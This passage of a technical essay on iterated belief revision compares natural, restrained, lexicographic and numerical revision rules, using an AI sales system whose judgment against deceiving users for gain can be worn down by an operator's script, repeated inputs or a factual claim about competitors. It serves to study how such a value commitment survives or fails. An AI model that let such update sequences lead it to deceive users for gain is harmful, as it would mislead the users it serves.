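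The earlier input does leave a trace in the ordering, however. After accepting a and then ¬m, the sales system is in this state:

{¬ma, ¬m¬a} | {ma} | {m¬a}

If the system now accepts m again, the best world is ma, so it also believes a again. If it had never accepted a, it would have recovered only m. In effect, as long as the system believes m, it also believes that it should follow the script.

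*Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) describes natural revision as applying new information only to the situations the agent currently finds most believable, and lexicographic revision as applying it to all situations. In one of its examples, a hunter believes that a bird is red because a postman reported seeing a red bird in a thicket. When the hunter finds no bird there, he has no reason to go on believing that it is red. Natural revision suits this kind of report. Lexicographic revision suits information that does not depend on what the postman saw, such as a zoologist's reading that red birds have started to settle in the area. An agent that has only an ordering of situations and a new sentence cannot tell which kind of information it has received, so it will sometimes be wrong if it always uses the same rule.

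### The wildlife park

Booth and Meyer give a counterexample to lexicographic revision. A visitor to a wildlife park sees a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify as a bird or a land animal. A bystander who knows the area says that, since the creature is red, it is a bird. The visitor has no reason to doubt this and accepts that if the creature is red, then it is a bird. The creature then comes closer and turns out not to be a bird. The visitor should trust the original observation and conclude that the bystander was wrong.

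Lexicographic revision gives the opposite result. The visitor starts with the two worlds in which the creature is red above the two in which it is not. The bystander's remark is false only if the creature is red and not a bird, so that world drops to the bottom. When the visitor sees that the creature is not a bird, two worlds remain, and the one in which it is not red now ranks higher. The visitor therefore concludes that it is not red, although nobody has reported another colour. Under natural revision, the world in which the creature is red and not a bird stays in second place, so the visitor still believes that it is red.

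Neither the bystander's remark nor the closer look alone would have made the visitor give up the original observation, but together they imply that it was wrong. The judgment m is in the same position when the sales system accepts its script and then learns "not both". Under lexicographic revision, m's prior entrenchment makes no difference. Even if a hundred levels had separated ¬ma from m¬a, ¬ma would still have become more plausible than m¬a as soon as the system accepted a. Booth and Meyer object that Recalcitrance makes an input's survival of the next one depend only on the logical relation between the two, and not on the agent's existing epistemic state.

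The example works partly because a clear view is usually better evidence than a stranger's remark. If the visitor had glimpsed the creature at dusk and the bystander were the park's biologist, doubting the colour would be more sensible. A defender of lexicographic revision could say that the rule is meant for cases like that, in which later information is also better, but then someone has to check that it is better before using the rule.

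The system does not lose m for good in this case. After accepting "not both" under lexicographic revision, it has the following ordering:

{¬ma} | {m¬a} | {¬m¬a} | {ma}

If the agent later learns that it should not follow the script, the best remaining world is m¬a, so it believes m again. Until then, it keeps following the script and believing that deceiving users for gain is acceptable.

### Which commitment came first?

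In both counterexamples the agent starts with one settled belief. How each rule treats the age of a belief is easier to see if the agent starts with no opinions. Suppose all four worlds are tied, and the agent accepts m and a, in either order, before learning "not both".

| What the system accepts before "not both" | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| m, then a | keeps m | keeps a |
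| a, then m | keeps a | keeps m |
| "m and a" as one input | keeps neither | keeps neither |

Natural revision keeps the older commitment, while lexicographic revision keeps the newer one. So natural revision protects m from the script only because m came first. If the operator had installed the script before anyone taught the system not to deceive users, natural revision would have protected the script from the moral judgment.

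Spohn thought it a serious defect in both rules that the order of learning matters here. He accepted that order may matter when two pieces of information conflict. But normally information accumulates, and then it should not matter whether an agent learns two things in one order, in the other, or both at once. The commitments m and a are logically independent, and the system believes both whichever way it learned them. Yet each way of learning them leads to a different ordering, and the difference shows when the system then learns "not both".

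Rott (2009), in *Shifting Priorities*, represents an epistemic state as a list of sentences in order of priority. For the sales system, the starting list contains only m. Natural revision adds a below m, while lexicographic revision adds a above m and "m or a" above them both. The extra entry ensures that the system keeps m if it later learns that a is false.

The two rules therefore make different assumptions about recency. The success postulate already gives the newest input priority over everything the agent believed before. Lexicographic revision extends this to earlier inputs, giving each one priority over everything that came before it. Booth and Meyer describe this as a shift from assuming that the most recent information is best to assuming that more recent information is always better.

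Natural revision treats recency inconsistently. The newest input overrides everything that contradicts it, but the agent entrenches it as weakly as possible, so at the next conflict the agent may have to give it up in favor of much older beliefs. Hans Rott, quoted by Booth and Meyer, calls this problem temporal incoherence. His principle is that if recency affects how strongly an agent holds information, it should do so systematically. This seems a fair criticism of natural revision, but it does not show that lexicographic revision is right, because an agent could also be consistent by giving recency no weight beyond what Success requires.

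A defender of natural revision could reply that accepting a claim is different from holding it firmly. On the reading of Success that Friedman and Halpern discuss, the agent decides to accept the input before revising, and this decision need not settle how firmly to hold it. That is a good reason to separate acceptance from firmness, but natural revision sets the firmness of every new input in the same way, however good the evidence for it.

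### How firmly should an agent accept an input?

Spohn concluded that no single degree of firmness is right for every input, so an agent needs to know how firmly to accept each one. To represent this, he replaced the ordering of worlds with numerical grades. The most plausible worlds have grade 0, and less plausible worlds have higher grades. An agent believes a sentence with firmness k if the most plausible world in which the sentence is false has grade k.

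Suppose that the sales system believes m with firmness k and has no view on a. The worlds ma and m¬a then have grade 0, while ¬ma and ¬m¬a have grade k. To accept a with firmness f, the system adds f to the grades of the two worlds in which a is false:

| World | Grade before accepting a | Grade afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ma | 0 | 0 |
| m¬a | 0 | f |
| ¬ma | k | k |
| ¬m¬a | k | k + f |

If the system then learns "not both", what it believes depends on whether m¬a or ¬ma has the lower grade. It keeps m if it believed m more firmly than it accepted the script (f is less than k), rejects m if f is greater than k, and has no view on m if they are equal. If the system learns ¬m instead, it keeps a for any positive f, since ¬ma has a lower grade than ¬m¬a. So if f is positive and less than k, the system keeps m in the case modelled on the wildlife park and keeps a in the case modelled on the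 red bird.

The order of arrival also doesn't matter here. If the system starts with no opinions and accepts m with firmness k and a with firmness f, it ends up with the same four grades whichever comes first. Spohn proved a more general version of this result and showed that an agent can reverse any such change, whereas under natural or lexicographic revision an agent generally cannot reconstruct the old ordering from the new one.

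Someone has to supply the numbers, though, and Rott points out that they are often hard to obtain. He proposes bounded revision, which uses no numbers. Each input comes with a second sentence that limits how firmly the agent accepts it. Roughly, the agent starts with the most plausible worlds in which the input is true and promotes them level by level for as long as the second sentence also holds in them, then promotes one more level. This gives natural revision if the second sentence is a contradiction and lexicographic revision if it is a logical truth. Other choices can give results in between. Someone still has to choose the second sentence for each input, and for the sales system that choice can decide whether m survives "not both".

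## What does restrained revision change, and why are there three standard rules?

Restrained revision avoids the losses seen with the other two rules. The sales system keeps its script when it learns ¬m, and keeps m when it learns "not both". Unlike Spohn's method, the rule requires only an ordering of worlds, not numbers. Booth, Chopra and Meyer gave the first version of the rule in *Restrained Revision*, and Booth and Meyer later developed it. They arrived at it by adding two conditions to the Darwiche–Pearl postulates: P, which protects recent inputs, and D, which protects older beliefs.

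### Surviving the next input

Suppose an agent accepts p and then q. If accepting q alone would not have led it to believe ¬p, postulate P requires it to believe p afterwards. In the red bird case, learning that the animal was not a bird would not by itself have convinced the observers that it was not red, so they must still believe it is red after the expert's verdict. For the same reason, the sales system must keep a when it learns ¬m.

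P combines the condition of C4 with the conclusion of C3, and it is stronger than the two together. In terms of worlds, if a world with p was at least as plausible as a world without p, it must become strictly more plausible once the agent accepts p. C4 lets two tied worlds stay tied, but P does not. Suppose q is true in only those two worlds. Accepting q alone leaves the agent with no view on p, so P requires it to believe p after accepting p and then q. It will do so only if accepting p has made the world with p more plausible than the other.

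Jin and Thielscher reached the same postulate separately, under the name Independence, by studying how one belief can depend on another. They say one belief depends on another if the agent would give up the first on learning that the second is false. Under natural revision, the observers' belief that the animal is red depends on their belief that it is a bird, although its colour has nothing to do with its species. C1–C4 allow this because none of them requires an agent to form new conditional beliefs. P requires the observers to form the one they need, which is that the animal would be red even if it were not a bird.

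Booth and Meyer call a rule admissible if it satisfies the AGM postulates (with their stronger version of Extensionality), C1, C2 and P. Natural revision is not admissible, because it leaves ties below the top level unchanged. Of the four orderings that C1–C4 allow after the sales system accepts a, P excludes only the m-first state, where ¬ma and ¬m¬a are tied. The other three lead to three different verdicts on m when the system learns "not both". P does not apply to that sequence, because "not both" alone would have led the system to reject a.

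Booth and Chandler challenge P with one of their party examples. A person believes that a party is off, so neither Sam nor Pam will be there. The person also believes that Sam and Pam avoid each other whenever they are on bad terms, but does not know whether they are now. Learning only that Sam was going would convince the person that the party was on, but leave them with no view about Pam. P therefore requires someone who learns that Pam is going, and then that Sam is, to believe that both are. Booth and Chandler think a reasonable person could instead suspend judgment about Pam.

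P still seems the better guide here. Given that Sam was going, Pam's presence and absence were equally plausible at the start. The person has since accepted that Pam is going, which should be enough to break the tie. Booth and Chandler (2018) themselves assume P in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*.

### How restrained revision works

The agent first moves the most plausible worlds in which the input is true to the top, as in natural revision. It then looks for remaining levels that contain both worlds where the input is true and worlds where it is false. It splits each of these levels in two, with the worlds where the input is true on the upper half. Everything else stays in order. When the sales system accepts a from its starting state, the result is:

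{ma} | {m¬a} | {¬ma} | {¬m¬a}

The world ma has moved to the top, and the old lower level has split because a is true in ¬ma and false in ¬m¬a. If the system now learns that m and a are not both true, the best remaining world is m¬a, so it keeps m and drops the script. If it learns ¬m instead, the best remaining world is ¬ma, so it keeps the script.

Spohn's method gives the same ordering if the system accepts a with a firmness f that is positive but less than k, its firmness in believing m. More generally, for any input on which the agent has no view, restrained revision gives the ordering that Spohn's method would give if f were positive but smaller than every existing difference in grade. Such an input can break ties but cannot reverse even a slight preference.

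This protects m from the script, but only because m came first. If the system starts with no opinions, accepts a, then accepts m, and then learns "not both", it keeps a and gives up m, just as it would under natural revision. Rehearsing m helps only where worlds with m are tied with worlds without it. After the system accepts a and then m, there are no such ties, so it can rehearse m indefinitely and will still give it up when it learns "not both". Under lexicographic revision, rehearsing m once would be enough for the system to keep it.

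Booth and Meyer also show that the rule combines two older ones, "backwards" revision followed by natural revision. In backwards revision, which Papini studied, the old ordering has priority and the input only breaks ties. This reverses the priorities of lexicographic revision and does not guarantee that the agent will believe the input. Suppose the sales system has accepted a and now receives ¬m. No worlds are tied, so backwards revision changes nothing and the system still believes m. Natural revision then moves ¬ma to the top, which satisfies Success.

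### When each input counts against the other

Two inputs counteract if an agent in its current state would reject either one after accepting only the other. If the agent accepts two such inputs in turn, condition D requires it to reject the first. In the starting state, a and "not both" counteract. If the system accepts a, it believes m and a, and so rejects "not both". If it accepts "not both", it keeps m, and so rejects a. D therefore requires a system that accepts a and then "not both" to reject a, which leaves m in place. The inputs a and ¬m do not counteract, because learning ¬m leaves the system with no view on a.

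Booth and Meyer proved that restrained revision is the only admissible rule that satisfies D. In terms of worlds, D prevents a world where the input is true from catching up with a more plausible world where it is false, unless it is one of those that move to the top. The proof then has to cover every pair of worlds below the top:

- If both worlds agree on the input, C1 and C2 keep their order.
- If they disagree and the world that satisfies the input was tied or ahead, P puts it ahead.
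- If that world was behind, D keeps it behind.

No pair is left open. Natural revision satisfies D but violates P, and lexicographic revision satisfies P but violates D.

The result also gives a simple way to work out an agent's beliefs after two inputs. Under restrained revision, accepting p and then q leads to the same beliefs as accepting q alone if p and q counteract. Otherwise, it leads to the same beliefs as accepting "p and q" at once.

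In an example from Jin and Thielscher, the older belief is a moral one. Alice's parents taught her that no one who has told a lie is a good person. After a first date with Bob, she believes he is good. A reliable friend then tells her Bob is a liar, and she accepts this. Lexicographic revision requires her to keep her good opinion of Bob and abandon her parents' rule, whereas D requires her to keep the rule and change her mind about Bob. Jin and Thielscher claim only that D's result is at least as reasonable. Their caution seems right, since a rule that condemns anyone who has ever lied is probably too strict.

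Darwiche and Pearl rejected D because of a murder example, which Booth and Meyer retell. An investigator believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. Persuasive evidence then points to John, and later persuasive evidence points to Mary. D requires the investigator to conclude that Mary did it and John did not. Darwiche and Pearl think the investigator should conclude that both were involved.

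Booth and Meyer reply that this assumes more recent information should take precedence. The belief in a single murderer came first, but it may rest on better evidence than what came later. They point out that D gives the right answer in the wildlife park, where the visitor should trust the original observation. This defends the belief in a single murderer well, but it does not explain why the investigator should be sure the murderer was Mary. If the evidence against each suspect is equally persuasive and only one of them is guilty, the natural response is to be unsure which. D favours Mary because the evidence against her came last and Success requires the investigator to accept it.

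D does worse when the two inputs have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that the sales system accepts a under restrained revision, later accepts ¬a, and then accepts ¬m. Just before the last input, its ordering is:

{m¬a} | {ma} | {¬ma} | {¬m¬a}

The best world without m is ¬ma, so on accepting ¬m the system again believes that it should follow the script, even though it last learned that it should not. D requires this because ¬a and ¬m counteracted just before the system accepted ¬a. The system then believed both m and a, and would have kept either one if it had given up the other. This doesn't mean that either input is evidence against the other. Booth and Meyer prove a general version of this result for the rule. Under lexicographic revision, the system would continue to reject the script.

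Jin and Thielscher discuss a similar, earlier case from Nayak and colleagues. An agent believes that Tweety is a singing bird but sees no strong connection between singing and being a bird. It learns that Tweety is not a bird, and later that Tweety does not sing. Nayak and colleagues thought the agent should obviously accept both, but under D it must conclude that Tweety is a bird after all. Jin and Thielscher reply that this conclusion could be reasonable if the agent was firmly convinced from the start that Tweety either sings or is a bird. But that is a reason to leave the question open, as P does, whereas D requires the same conclusion for every agent with this ordering.

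Booth and Chandler's original party example has the same form. Under D, someone who learns first that Pam is going and then that Sam is going must conclude that Pam is staying at home, even if the two have never met. The ordering shows that each input was unlikely given the other, but not whether one is a reason to doubt the other.

Booth and Meyer think that an agent should switch rules as its sources and circumstances change, and they do not claim that restrained revision is the best admissible rule. They suggest adding structure to the epistemic state so that the state determines which rule to use. The agent would then need a further rule for revising the added structure, and perhaps more structure to choose that rule. They conjecture that this regress ends, but they have no proof.

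### Why exactly three rules remain

C1–C4 allow many rules besides natural, restrained and lexicographic revision. Chandler and Booth proved that adding one principle, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, excludes all the others. The principle comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group ranking. There, it requires the group's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how each member ranks those two. In belief revision, it requires the new order of two worlds to depend only on their old order and on whether each satisfies the input. It doesn't apply if either world is among the most plausible worlds that satisfy the input, because AGM already determines where those go.

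*Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* (Chandler and Booth, 2019) gave an earlier version of the theorem, which also assumed that how worlds are labelled makes no difference. The later paper corrected a mistake in the proof and showed that this assumption follows from the others. A rule that satisfies all the conditions must therefore treat every pair of worlds outside the exception in the same way.

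Let x and y be two such worlds, and suppose that only x satisfies the input. C1–C4 leave two options if the worlds were tied and three if x was behind, which makes six possible rules:

| If x and y were tied | If x was behind y | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| they stay tied | x stays behind | natural revision |
| x moves ahead | x stays behind | restrained revision |
| x moves ahead | x moves ahead | lexicographic revision |
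| they stay tied | x draws level | none |
| x moves ahead | x draws level | none |
| they stay tied | x moves ahead | none |

The last three fail because they cannot always produce an ordering that satisfies C1. Take the ordering {m¬a} | {ma} | {¬ma} | {¬m¬a} again, with the input "not both", which is false only in ma. If worlds that were behind ma draw level with it, ¬ma and ¬m¬a both become tied with ma and therefore with each other. But the input is true in both, and ¬ma was more plausible, so C1 requires ¬ma to stay ahead of ¬m¬a. This eliminates both rules under which x draws level.

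The example for the last row starts from {m¬a} | {ma, ¬ma} | {¬m¬a} and uses the same input. The world ¬ma stays tied with ma, while ¬m¬a moves ahead of ma. So ¬m¬a is now ahead of ¬ma, which again violates C1.

When the sales system accepts a, Darwiche and Pearl's numerical rule makes ¬ma as plausible as m¬a, so the system has no view on m if it then learns "not both". This resembles one of the rules just eliminated, but the numerical rule avoids the contradiction by taking distance into account. When the agent does not already disbelieve the input, a world that fits the input and was one grade less plausible than a world that doesn't becomes equally plausible, but one that was two grades less plausible remains less plausible.

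### What is doubtful about the extra principle

Under Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, a rule cannot depend on how far apart two worlds were before revision. Yet this distance seems relevant to whether the script should displace m. A system that only slightly preferred m¬a to ¬ma has less reason to resist the script than one that found ¬ma almost unthinkable. Restrained revision keeps m in both cases, and lexicographic revision gives it up in both.

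Jin and Thielscher's rule, reinforcement revision, uses numerical grades and satisfies C1, C2 and P however firmly the agent accepts each input. If an agent believes m with firmness 5 and accepts it again with firmness 2, reinforcement revision raises the firmness to 7, whereas Spohn's method lowers it to 2. Jin and Thielscher think adding the two values is appropriate when independent sources report the same thing. The theorem excludes both this rule and Darwiche and Pearl's, so anyone who finds either reasonable has grounds to reject the extra principle.

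The number of surviving rules also depends on the exception for the most plausible worlds that satisfy the input. Chandler and Booth show that without this exception, only lexicographic revision remains. They apply Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, treating the old ordering and the input as two voters. The theorem implies that one voter must be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Success rules out the old ordering as dictator, so the input must be the dictator, which makes the rule lexicographic revision.

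Chandler and Booth have reservations too. The principle implies that nothing in an agent's epistemic state matters to revision except its plausibility ordering, which they consider a problem because of cases like the party. They also apply the principle to contraction, in which an agent stops believing something without accepting its negation. The principle seems just as plausible there and again leaves three rules. But some reasonable ways of defining contraction in terms of revision do not match these three rules with the three revision rules.

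Booth and Chandler's 2018 proposal drops the part of the principle that reduces the state to an ordering. Their model gives each world two positions on a plausibility scale. A world takes its better position if the input is true in that world and its worse position if the input is false. A step of natural revision then ensures that the agent believes the input. The result is restrained revision if each world's two positions are very close together, and lexicographic revision if every world's better position is above every other world's worse one.

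Between these extremes, the sales system keeps m after learning "not both" if the worse position of m¬a is above the better position of ¬ma. It gives up m if the worse position of m¬a is below, and has no view on m if the two positions coincide. Two systems with the same ordering can therefore respond differently to the same script. The model determines the new ordering but not the new pairs of positions, so it does not determine how the system will respond to the next input.

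## Does a protected judgment survive many updates that do not contradict it?

An update is individually harmless if the system would still believe m after accepting that update alone in the starting state. The script is individually harmless, and so is "not both". An operator could check for this by trying each planned update on a fresh copy of the system and seeing whether m survives. But the operator will install all the updates on one system, perhaps hundreds of them, in whatever order they are ready. m survives any such series under natural and restrained revision, but under lexicographic revision two individually harmless updates can be enough to remove it.

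### Why harmless updates stay harmless

Booth and Meyer proved part of this for restrained revision. If each input is consistent with everything the agent believed at the start, the agent keeps all those beliefs throughout the series, even if the inputs contradict one another. The sales system starts out believing only m and its consequences, so the result covers every series of inputs that are each consistent with m.

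Booth and Meyer's result does not cover a system with further beliefs that an input contradicts. In the m-first state, for example, the system believes both m and a. The input "not both m and a" contradicts these beliefs taken together, although accepting it would make the system give up only a. A small change to Booth and Meyer's proof extends the result to such inputs, and to more rules. Under any rule that satisfies the AGM postulates, C1, C2, C3 and condition D, a system that believes m will still believe it after accepting any number of inputs that would each leave m in place if accepted alone, in any order and with any repetitions.

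The proof follows pairs of worlds. Let x be a world with m and y a world without m, and suppose that x starts out more plausible than y. The claim is that x stays more plausible throughout. Assume that this has held so far for every such pair, and let the next input be p. There are four cases:

- If p is true in both worlds, C1 keeps x ahead.
- If p is false in both, C2 keeps x ahead.
- If p is true only in x, C3 keeps x ahead.
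- If p is true only in y, D keeps x ahead, unless y is now one of the most plausible worlds with p, which move to the top.

Harmlessness rules out the exception in the last case. Since p is individually harmless, in the starting state m held in all the most plausible worlds with p. Let z be one of them. The world y also satisfies p but lacks m, so z started out more plausible than y. By assumption, z is still more plausible than y, so y is not among the most plausible worlds with p. D therefore applies, and x remains more plausible than y.

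The agent still believes m at the end. It believed m at the start, so some world where m is true was more plausible than every world where m is false. That world is still more plausible than all of them, so no world where m is false can be among the most plausible.

The proof does not depend on how a revision rule treats tied worlds, so it covers natural revision, restrained revision, and any rule that breaks some ties below the top and leaves others.

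The same argument shows that m stays protected as well as believed. If m was initially more entrenched than some commitment b, then the most plausible world where b is false was more plausible than every world where m is false. m must be true in that world, so the world remains more plausible than every world where m is false, and m stays more entrenched than b. The argument about z also shows that an input that would have been harmless at the start is harmless whenever it arrives. Under these rules, an operator who has tested an update on a fresh copy does not need to test it again after installing the others.

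### What the guarantee requires

Lexicographic revision fails in the last of the four cases because the script moves ¬ma above m¬a, and "not both" then removes m. Lexicographic revision also loses m if the two inputs come in the reverse order. In that case, "not both" moves ma to the bottom, below ¬ma, so ¬ma is the best world in which the script is true when the script arrives. Natural and restrained revision keep m in both orders and remove whichever of the two inputs came first.

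No condition weaker than D can guarantee, for every belief an agent might have, that individually harmless inputs never dislodge it. Suppose two inputs p and q counteract, meaning that the agent would reject either one after accepting only the other. The agent initially believes that p and q are not both true, and it would still believe this after accepting either one alone. Both inputs are therefore individually harmless to that belief. Under the guarantee, the agent must still hold the belief after accepting p and then q. Success requires it to accept q, so it must reject p, as D requires. Given the other postulates, D is therefore equivalent to the guarantee for two inputs, and the proof above extends the guarantee to any number.

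Darwiche and Pearl rejected this condition, and their murder case illustrates the guarantee. Neither the evidence against John nor the evidence against Mary is enough on its own to overturn the investigator's belief that they did not both commit the murder, but Darwiche and Pearl think the two pieces together should overturn it. It is hard to deny that evidence can work this way, because an investigator who can explain away any single clue may still have no good explanation for all of them.

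One might accept this for murders and still want the guarantee for m. The proof uses D only for pairs of worlds that disagree about m, so the agent could follow D for those pairs and, between worlds that agree about m, rank those where the input is true first, as in lexicographic revision. But these two rules together can violate C1. Suppose four worlds are ordered t, x, y, u from most to least plausible. The judgment m is false only in y, and the input is false only in x. Since x and u agree about m, the second rule moves u ahead of x. D keeps x ahead of y, so u also ends up ahead of y. But the input is true in both y and u, so C1 requires y to stay ahead of u.

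The compromise does work if every world with m ranks above every world without it, as in the sales system's starting state. Harmless inputs then never mix the two groups. An agent with several firm beliefs is often not in such a state, because it finds some worlds without m more plausible than some worlds with m.

### Ten further commitments

The theorem leaves open where m ends up relative to the commitments that arrive after it. A longer series makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the system starts with only two ranks of worlds, with every world where m is true in the upper rank and every world where m is false in the lower one. It then accepts n further commitments, a₁ to aₙ, one after another. They are logically independent of m and of each other, as a series of unrelated instructions from the operator might be. With n + 1 basic sentences there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ worlds, and m is true in half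 of them.

Every input is consistent with what the system already believes, so the AGM postulates determine its beliefs at each step. Under any of the three rules, it ends up believing m and all n commitments. The rules differ in where they put the highest-ranked world where m is false. That world starts at level 1, counting the top level as 0.

Natural revision splits only the top level, so the best world without the newest commitment is always at level 1, and every level below the top moves down by one. After n inputs, the best world without m is at level n + 1.

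Restrained revision has two steps, but only the tie-breaking step, which *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) calls refinement, matters in this series, because it already puts the best worlds that satisfy the input on top. Refinement splits every level, so each input doubles the number of levels occupied by worlds with m. These worlds occupy one level at the start and 2ⁿ at the end, so the best world without m is at level 2ⁿ.

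Lexicographic revision ranks every world where the newest commitment holds as more plausible than every world where it does not. After n revisions, the most plausible world is the one where m and all n commitments hold. The next is the one where all n commitments hold but m does not, so the most plausible world without m is still at level 1.

For ten commitments, the best world in which a given belief is false lies at these levels:

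| Belief | Natural | Restrained | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 11 | 1,024 | 1 |
| a₁ | 10 | 512 | 2 |
| a₂ | 9 | 256 | 4 |
| a₁₀ | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |

Restrained revision and natural revision put the eleven beliefs in the same order, with m the most entrenched and a₁₀ the least. Only the order of the levels affects what the system will believe next, so the difference in m's level does not mean that restrained revision makes m almost a hundred times safer than natural revision does.

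Suppose the system learns that either m is false or all ten commitments are false. Natural and restrained revision both keep m and give up all ten commitments, by a margin of one level. Under natural revision, the world where m holds and none of the ten does is at level 10, and the worlds where m is false start at level 11. Under restrained revision, the corresponding levels are 1,023 and 1,024. Lexicographic revision gives up m and keeps the ten, and it would do the same if m conflicted with only one of them.

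The additional levels under restrained revision help preserve the other ten commitments. If the system accepts ¬m, natural revision leaves it with no view on any of the ten, because all 1,024 worlds without m tie at level 11. Restrained revision has separated those worlds, so the system keeps all ten. If the system instead learns that a₁ is false, it loses only a₁ under restrained revision, but under natural revision it also loses a₂ to a₁₀, which is the red bird problem for each of those nine commitments.

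In the first two columns, m has a favourable position only because it came first. If the system starts with no opinions and accepts the ten commitments before m, the best world without m is at level 1 under natural and restrained revision, and at level 1,024 under lexicographic revision. If it accepts m after four of the commitments, natural and restrained revision rank m below those four and above the remaining six.

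The theorem still holds for a system that acquired m last, but fewer inputs count as harmless. In that system, learning that m and a₁₀ are not both true removes m under natural or restrained revision, because the most plausible remaining world is the one where all ten commitments are true and m is false. An operator testing that update on a copy would see the loss immediately. Under lexicographic revision, the same update would keep m and remove a₁₀.

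### Wearing a judgment down

None of the three rules counts repetitions of the script. Accepting a again immediately after accepting it changes nothing, even under lexicographic revision. Darwiche and Pearl's numerical operator does count repetitions, and it protects m within limits.

Like Spohn's method, the operator works on numerical grades. To accept an input, the agent finds the lowest grade among the worlds where the input is true and subtracts it from the grade of each of those worlds, so the best of them reaches 0. The agent then adds 1 to the grade of every world where the input is false. Jin and Thielscher's reinforcement revision generalises this by letting the added number vary between inputs.

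Suppose that the system believes m with firmness k and has no view on a. It then accepts a r times in a row:

| World | Grade at the start | After accepting a r times |
|---|---|---|
| ma | 0 | 0 |
| m¬a | 0 | r |
| ¬ma | k | k |
| ¬m¬a | k | k + r |

The system still believes m with firmness k, but its firmness in believing a has risen from zero to r. If the system then learns "not both", the firmer belief survives, as under Spohn's method. With k = 5, the system keeps m if it has accepted the script at most four times before learning this. After five times it has no view on m, and after six it rejects m. Measuring only how firmly the system believes m would show no change until the conflict.

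This seems reasonable for six independent reports. The operator gives the same result if one source has repeated the same claim six times, which is less reasonable.

Alternating between two inputs can overcome the margin, as repeating one input can. If the system alternately accepts a and "not both", its firmness in believing m falls by one with every input after the first. With k = 5, it has no view on m after the sixth input and rejects m after the seventh. Each input contradicts what the system believed just before it, so the system has to lift the worlds that fit the new input. The world ¬ma fits both inputs, so it rises each time.

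For the same reason, k is not the number of updates that the system can safely accept. The less plausible an input is when it arrives, the more plausible it makes the worlds that fit it, including those without m. Suppose that the system believes m with firmness 6 and accepts three independent commitments. The world where all three hold without m has grade 6, and the world where m holds without any of them has grade 3. The system then learns that one of these two worlds is the actual one. Both grades drop by 3, which puts the world without m at grade 3. A world where m holds with only the third commitment goes from grade 2 to grade 3. If the system next learns that the actual world is either that one or the same world without m, both drop to grade 0. Five inputs, each harmless on its own, have then left the system with no view on m, which it had believed with firmness 6.

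*Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) describes an operator that also responds to repetition but uses only an ordering of worlds. Each input moves the worlds where it is true up one level relative to the others. The agent may not believe an input the first time, but it will after enough repetitions. Similarly, the scientist in Friedman and Halpern's example does not give up her theory of falling objects after one trial but might after many.

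Without numbers, however, a margin for m has to come from levels that contain worlds. In the sales system's starting state, only one step separates the worlds with m from those without. Receiving the script once brings ¬ma level with m¬a, and receiving it again puts ¬ma ahead. If both had this ordering, a system that found deception almost unthinkable would respond the same way as one that only slightly preferred honesty. So a large margin requires either a number from outside or an ordering with many intermediate levels.

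### When a single update is enough

The theorem gives no protection against an input that would remove m by itself, and such an input need not mention m. Let c be the claim that the company's competitors routinely mislead their customers, and suppose that the system starts with this ordering:

{m¬c} | {¬mc} | {mc} | {¬m¬c}

The system believes that it should not deceive users for gain (m) and that its competitors are honest. In the second most plausible world, competitors deceive their customers (c) and it is acceptable for the system to do so too. If the system accepts c, that world becomes the most plausible and the system no longer believes m. The AGM postulates alone determine this result, so it is the same under natural, restrained and lexicographic revision and under the numerical operator. A filter that looked for sentences about the system's own conduct would have let c through, because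 c is a factual claim about other companies.

An agent can avoid this sudden reversal by giving up Success. Under Konieczny and Pino Pérez's operator, one input can never take an agent from believing m to believing ¬m. In this example, a single report of c makes ¬mc as plausible as m¬c, which leaves the agent undecided about m and its competitors.

For rules that satisfy Success, entrenchment still gives some protection. An input p can replace m with ¬m in one step only if the agent previously believed ¬p at least as firmly as m. If the agent believed ¬p less firmly, the most plausible world with p would be more plausible than every world without m, so m would hold in it. In the example, the system's belief that its competitors are honest is exactly as entrenched as m, because ¬mc is both the most plausible world in which m is false and the most plausible world in which the belief about competitors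 is false. If m had been more entrenched than that belief, the system would still have believed m after the news about competitors.

One way to try to guard m in advance is to tell the system that it should not mislead people even if its competitors do. This input, "if c then m", is false only in the dangerous world, ¬mc. Under lexicographic revision the safeguard works because ¬mc drops to the bottom of the ranking. When the system later accepts c, the best remaining world is mc, so it keeps m.

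Under natural and restrained revision, the safeguard has no effect. The system already believes "if c then m" because it believes m, and the ordering has no ties to break, so the ordering stays the same. When c arrives, the system gives up m, even though the two inputs together logically imply m. D requires this result, since each input would have led the system to reject the other. The numerical operator falls in between. If the grades run from 0 to 3 in the order shown, receiving the safeguard once leaves the system undecided about m when it accepts c, and receiving it twice is enough to keep m.

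A system that follows natural or restrained revision keeps m if it receives the news and the judgment as a single input, "c and m". The world mc moves to the top because it is the best world in which that input is true.

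## Can a protected judgment be made permanent?

No degree of entrenchment protects m from the input ¬m, because all three rules and the numerical operator satisfy Success. In the example with ten further commitments, restrained revision pushed the best world where m is false down to level 1,024, but a single input of ¬m would move that world to the top.

The operator could respond by entering m again. By C2, accepting ¬m and then m leads to the same beliefs as accepting m alone, so the system recovers everything it believed before ¬m arrived. It does not necessarily recover m's protection. Suppose that the sales system accepts the script, then ¬m, then m, and finally learns "not both":

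| Rule | "not both" straight after a | "not both" after a, ¬m and m |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | keeps m | rejects m |
| Restrained | keeps m | rejects m |
| Lexicographic | rejects m | keeps m |
| Numerical, with k = 5 | keeps m | no view on m |

Under restrained revision, the two extra inputs put the system in the a-first state. The input ¬m moves ¬ma to the top, and m then moves ma above it but leaves ¬ma in second place. Under the numerical operator, the system's firmness in believing m falls from 5 to 1, and it would have fallen to 1 from any higher number. Lexicographic revision does better here only because m is now more recent than the script.

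### What a series of inputs can reach

The postulates restrict how each input may change an ordering. Liberatore asks which orderings an agent can reach through some series of inputs. He proves that natural, lexicographic and restrained revision can each reverse any ordering, so that the least plausible worlds become the most plausible.

His construction builds the target ordering from the bottom up. The first input is a sentence true in exactly the worlds that belong on the lowest level of the target. The second is true in exactly the worlds that belong on the next level, and so on to the top. Each input moves its worlds above those moved by earlier inputs, which puts the levels in the right order. When an input arrives, all the worlds that satisfy it are on one level, so natural revision moves all of them. That leaves no more worlds for the other two rules to promote, so all three rules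 have the same effect.

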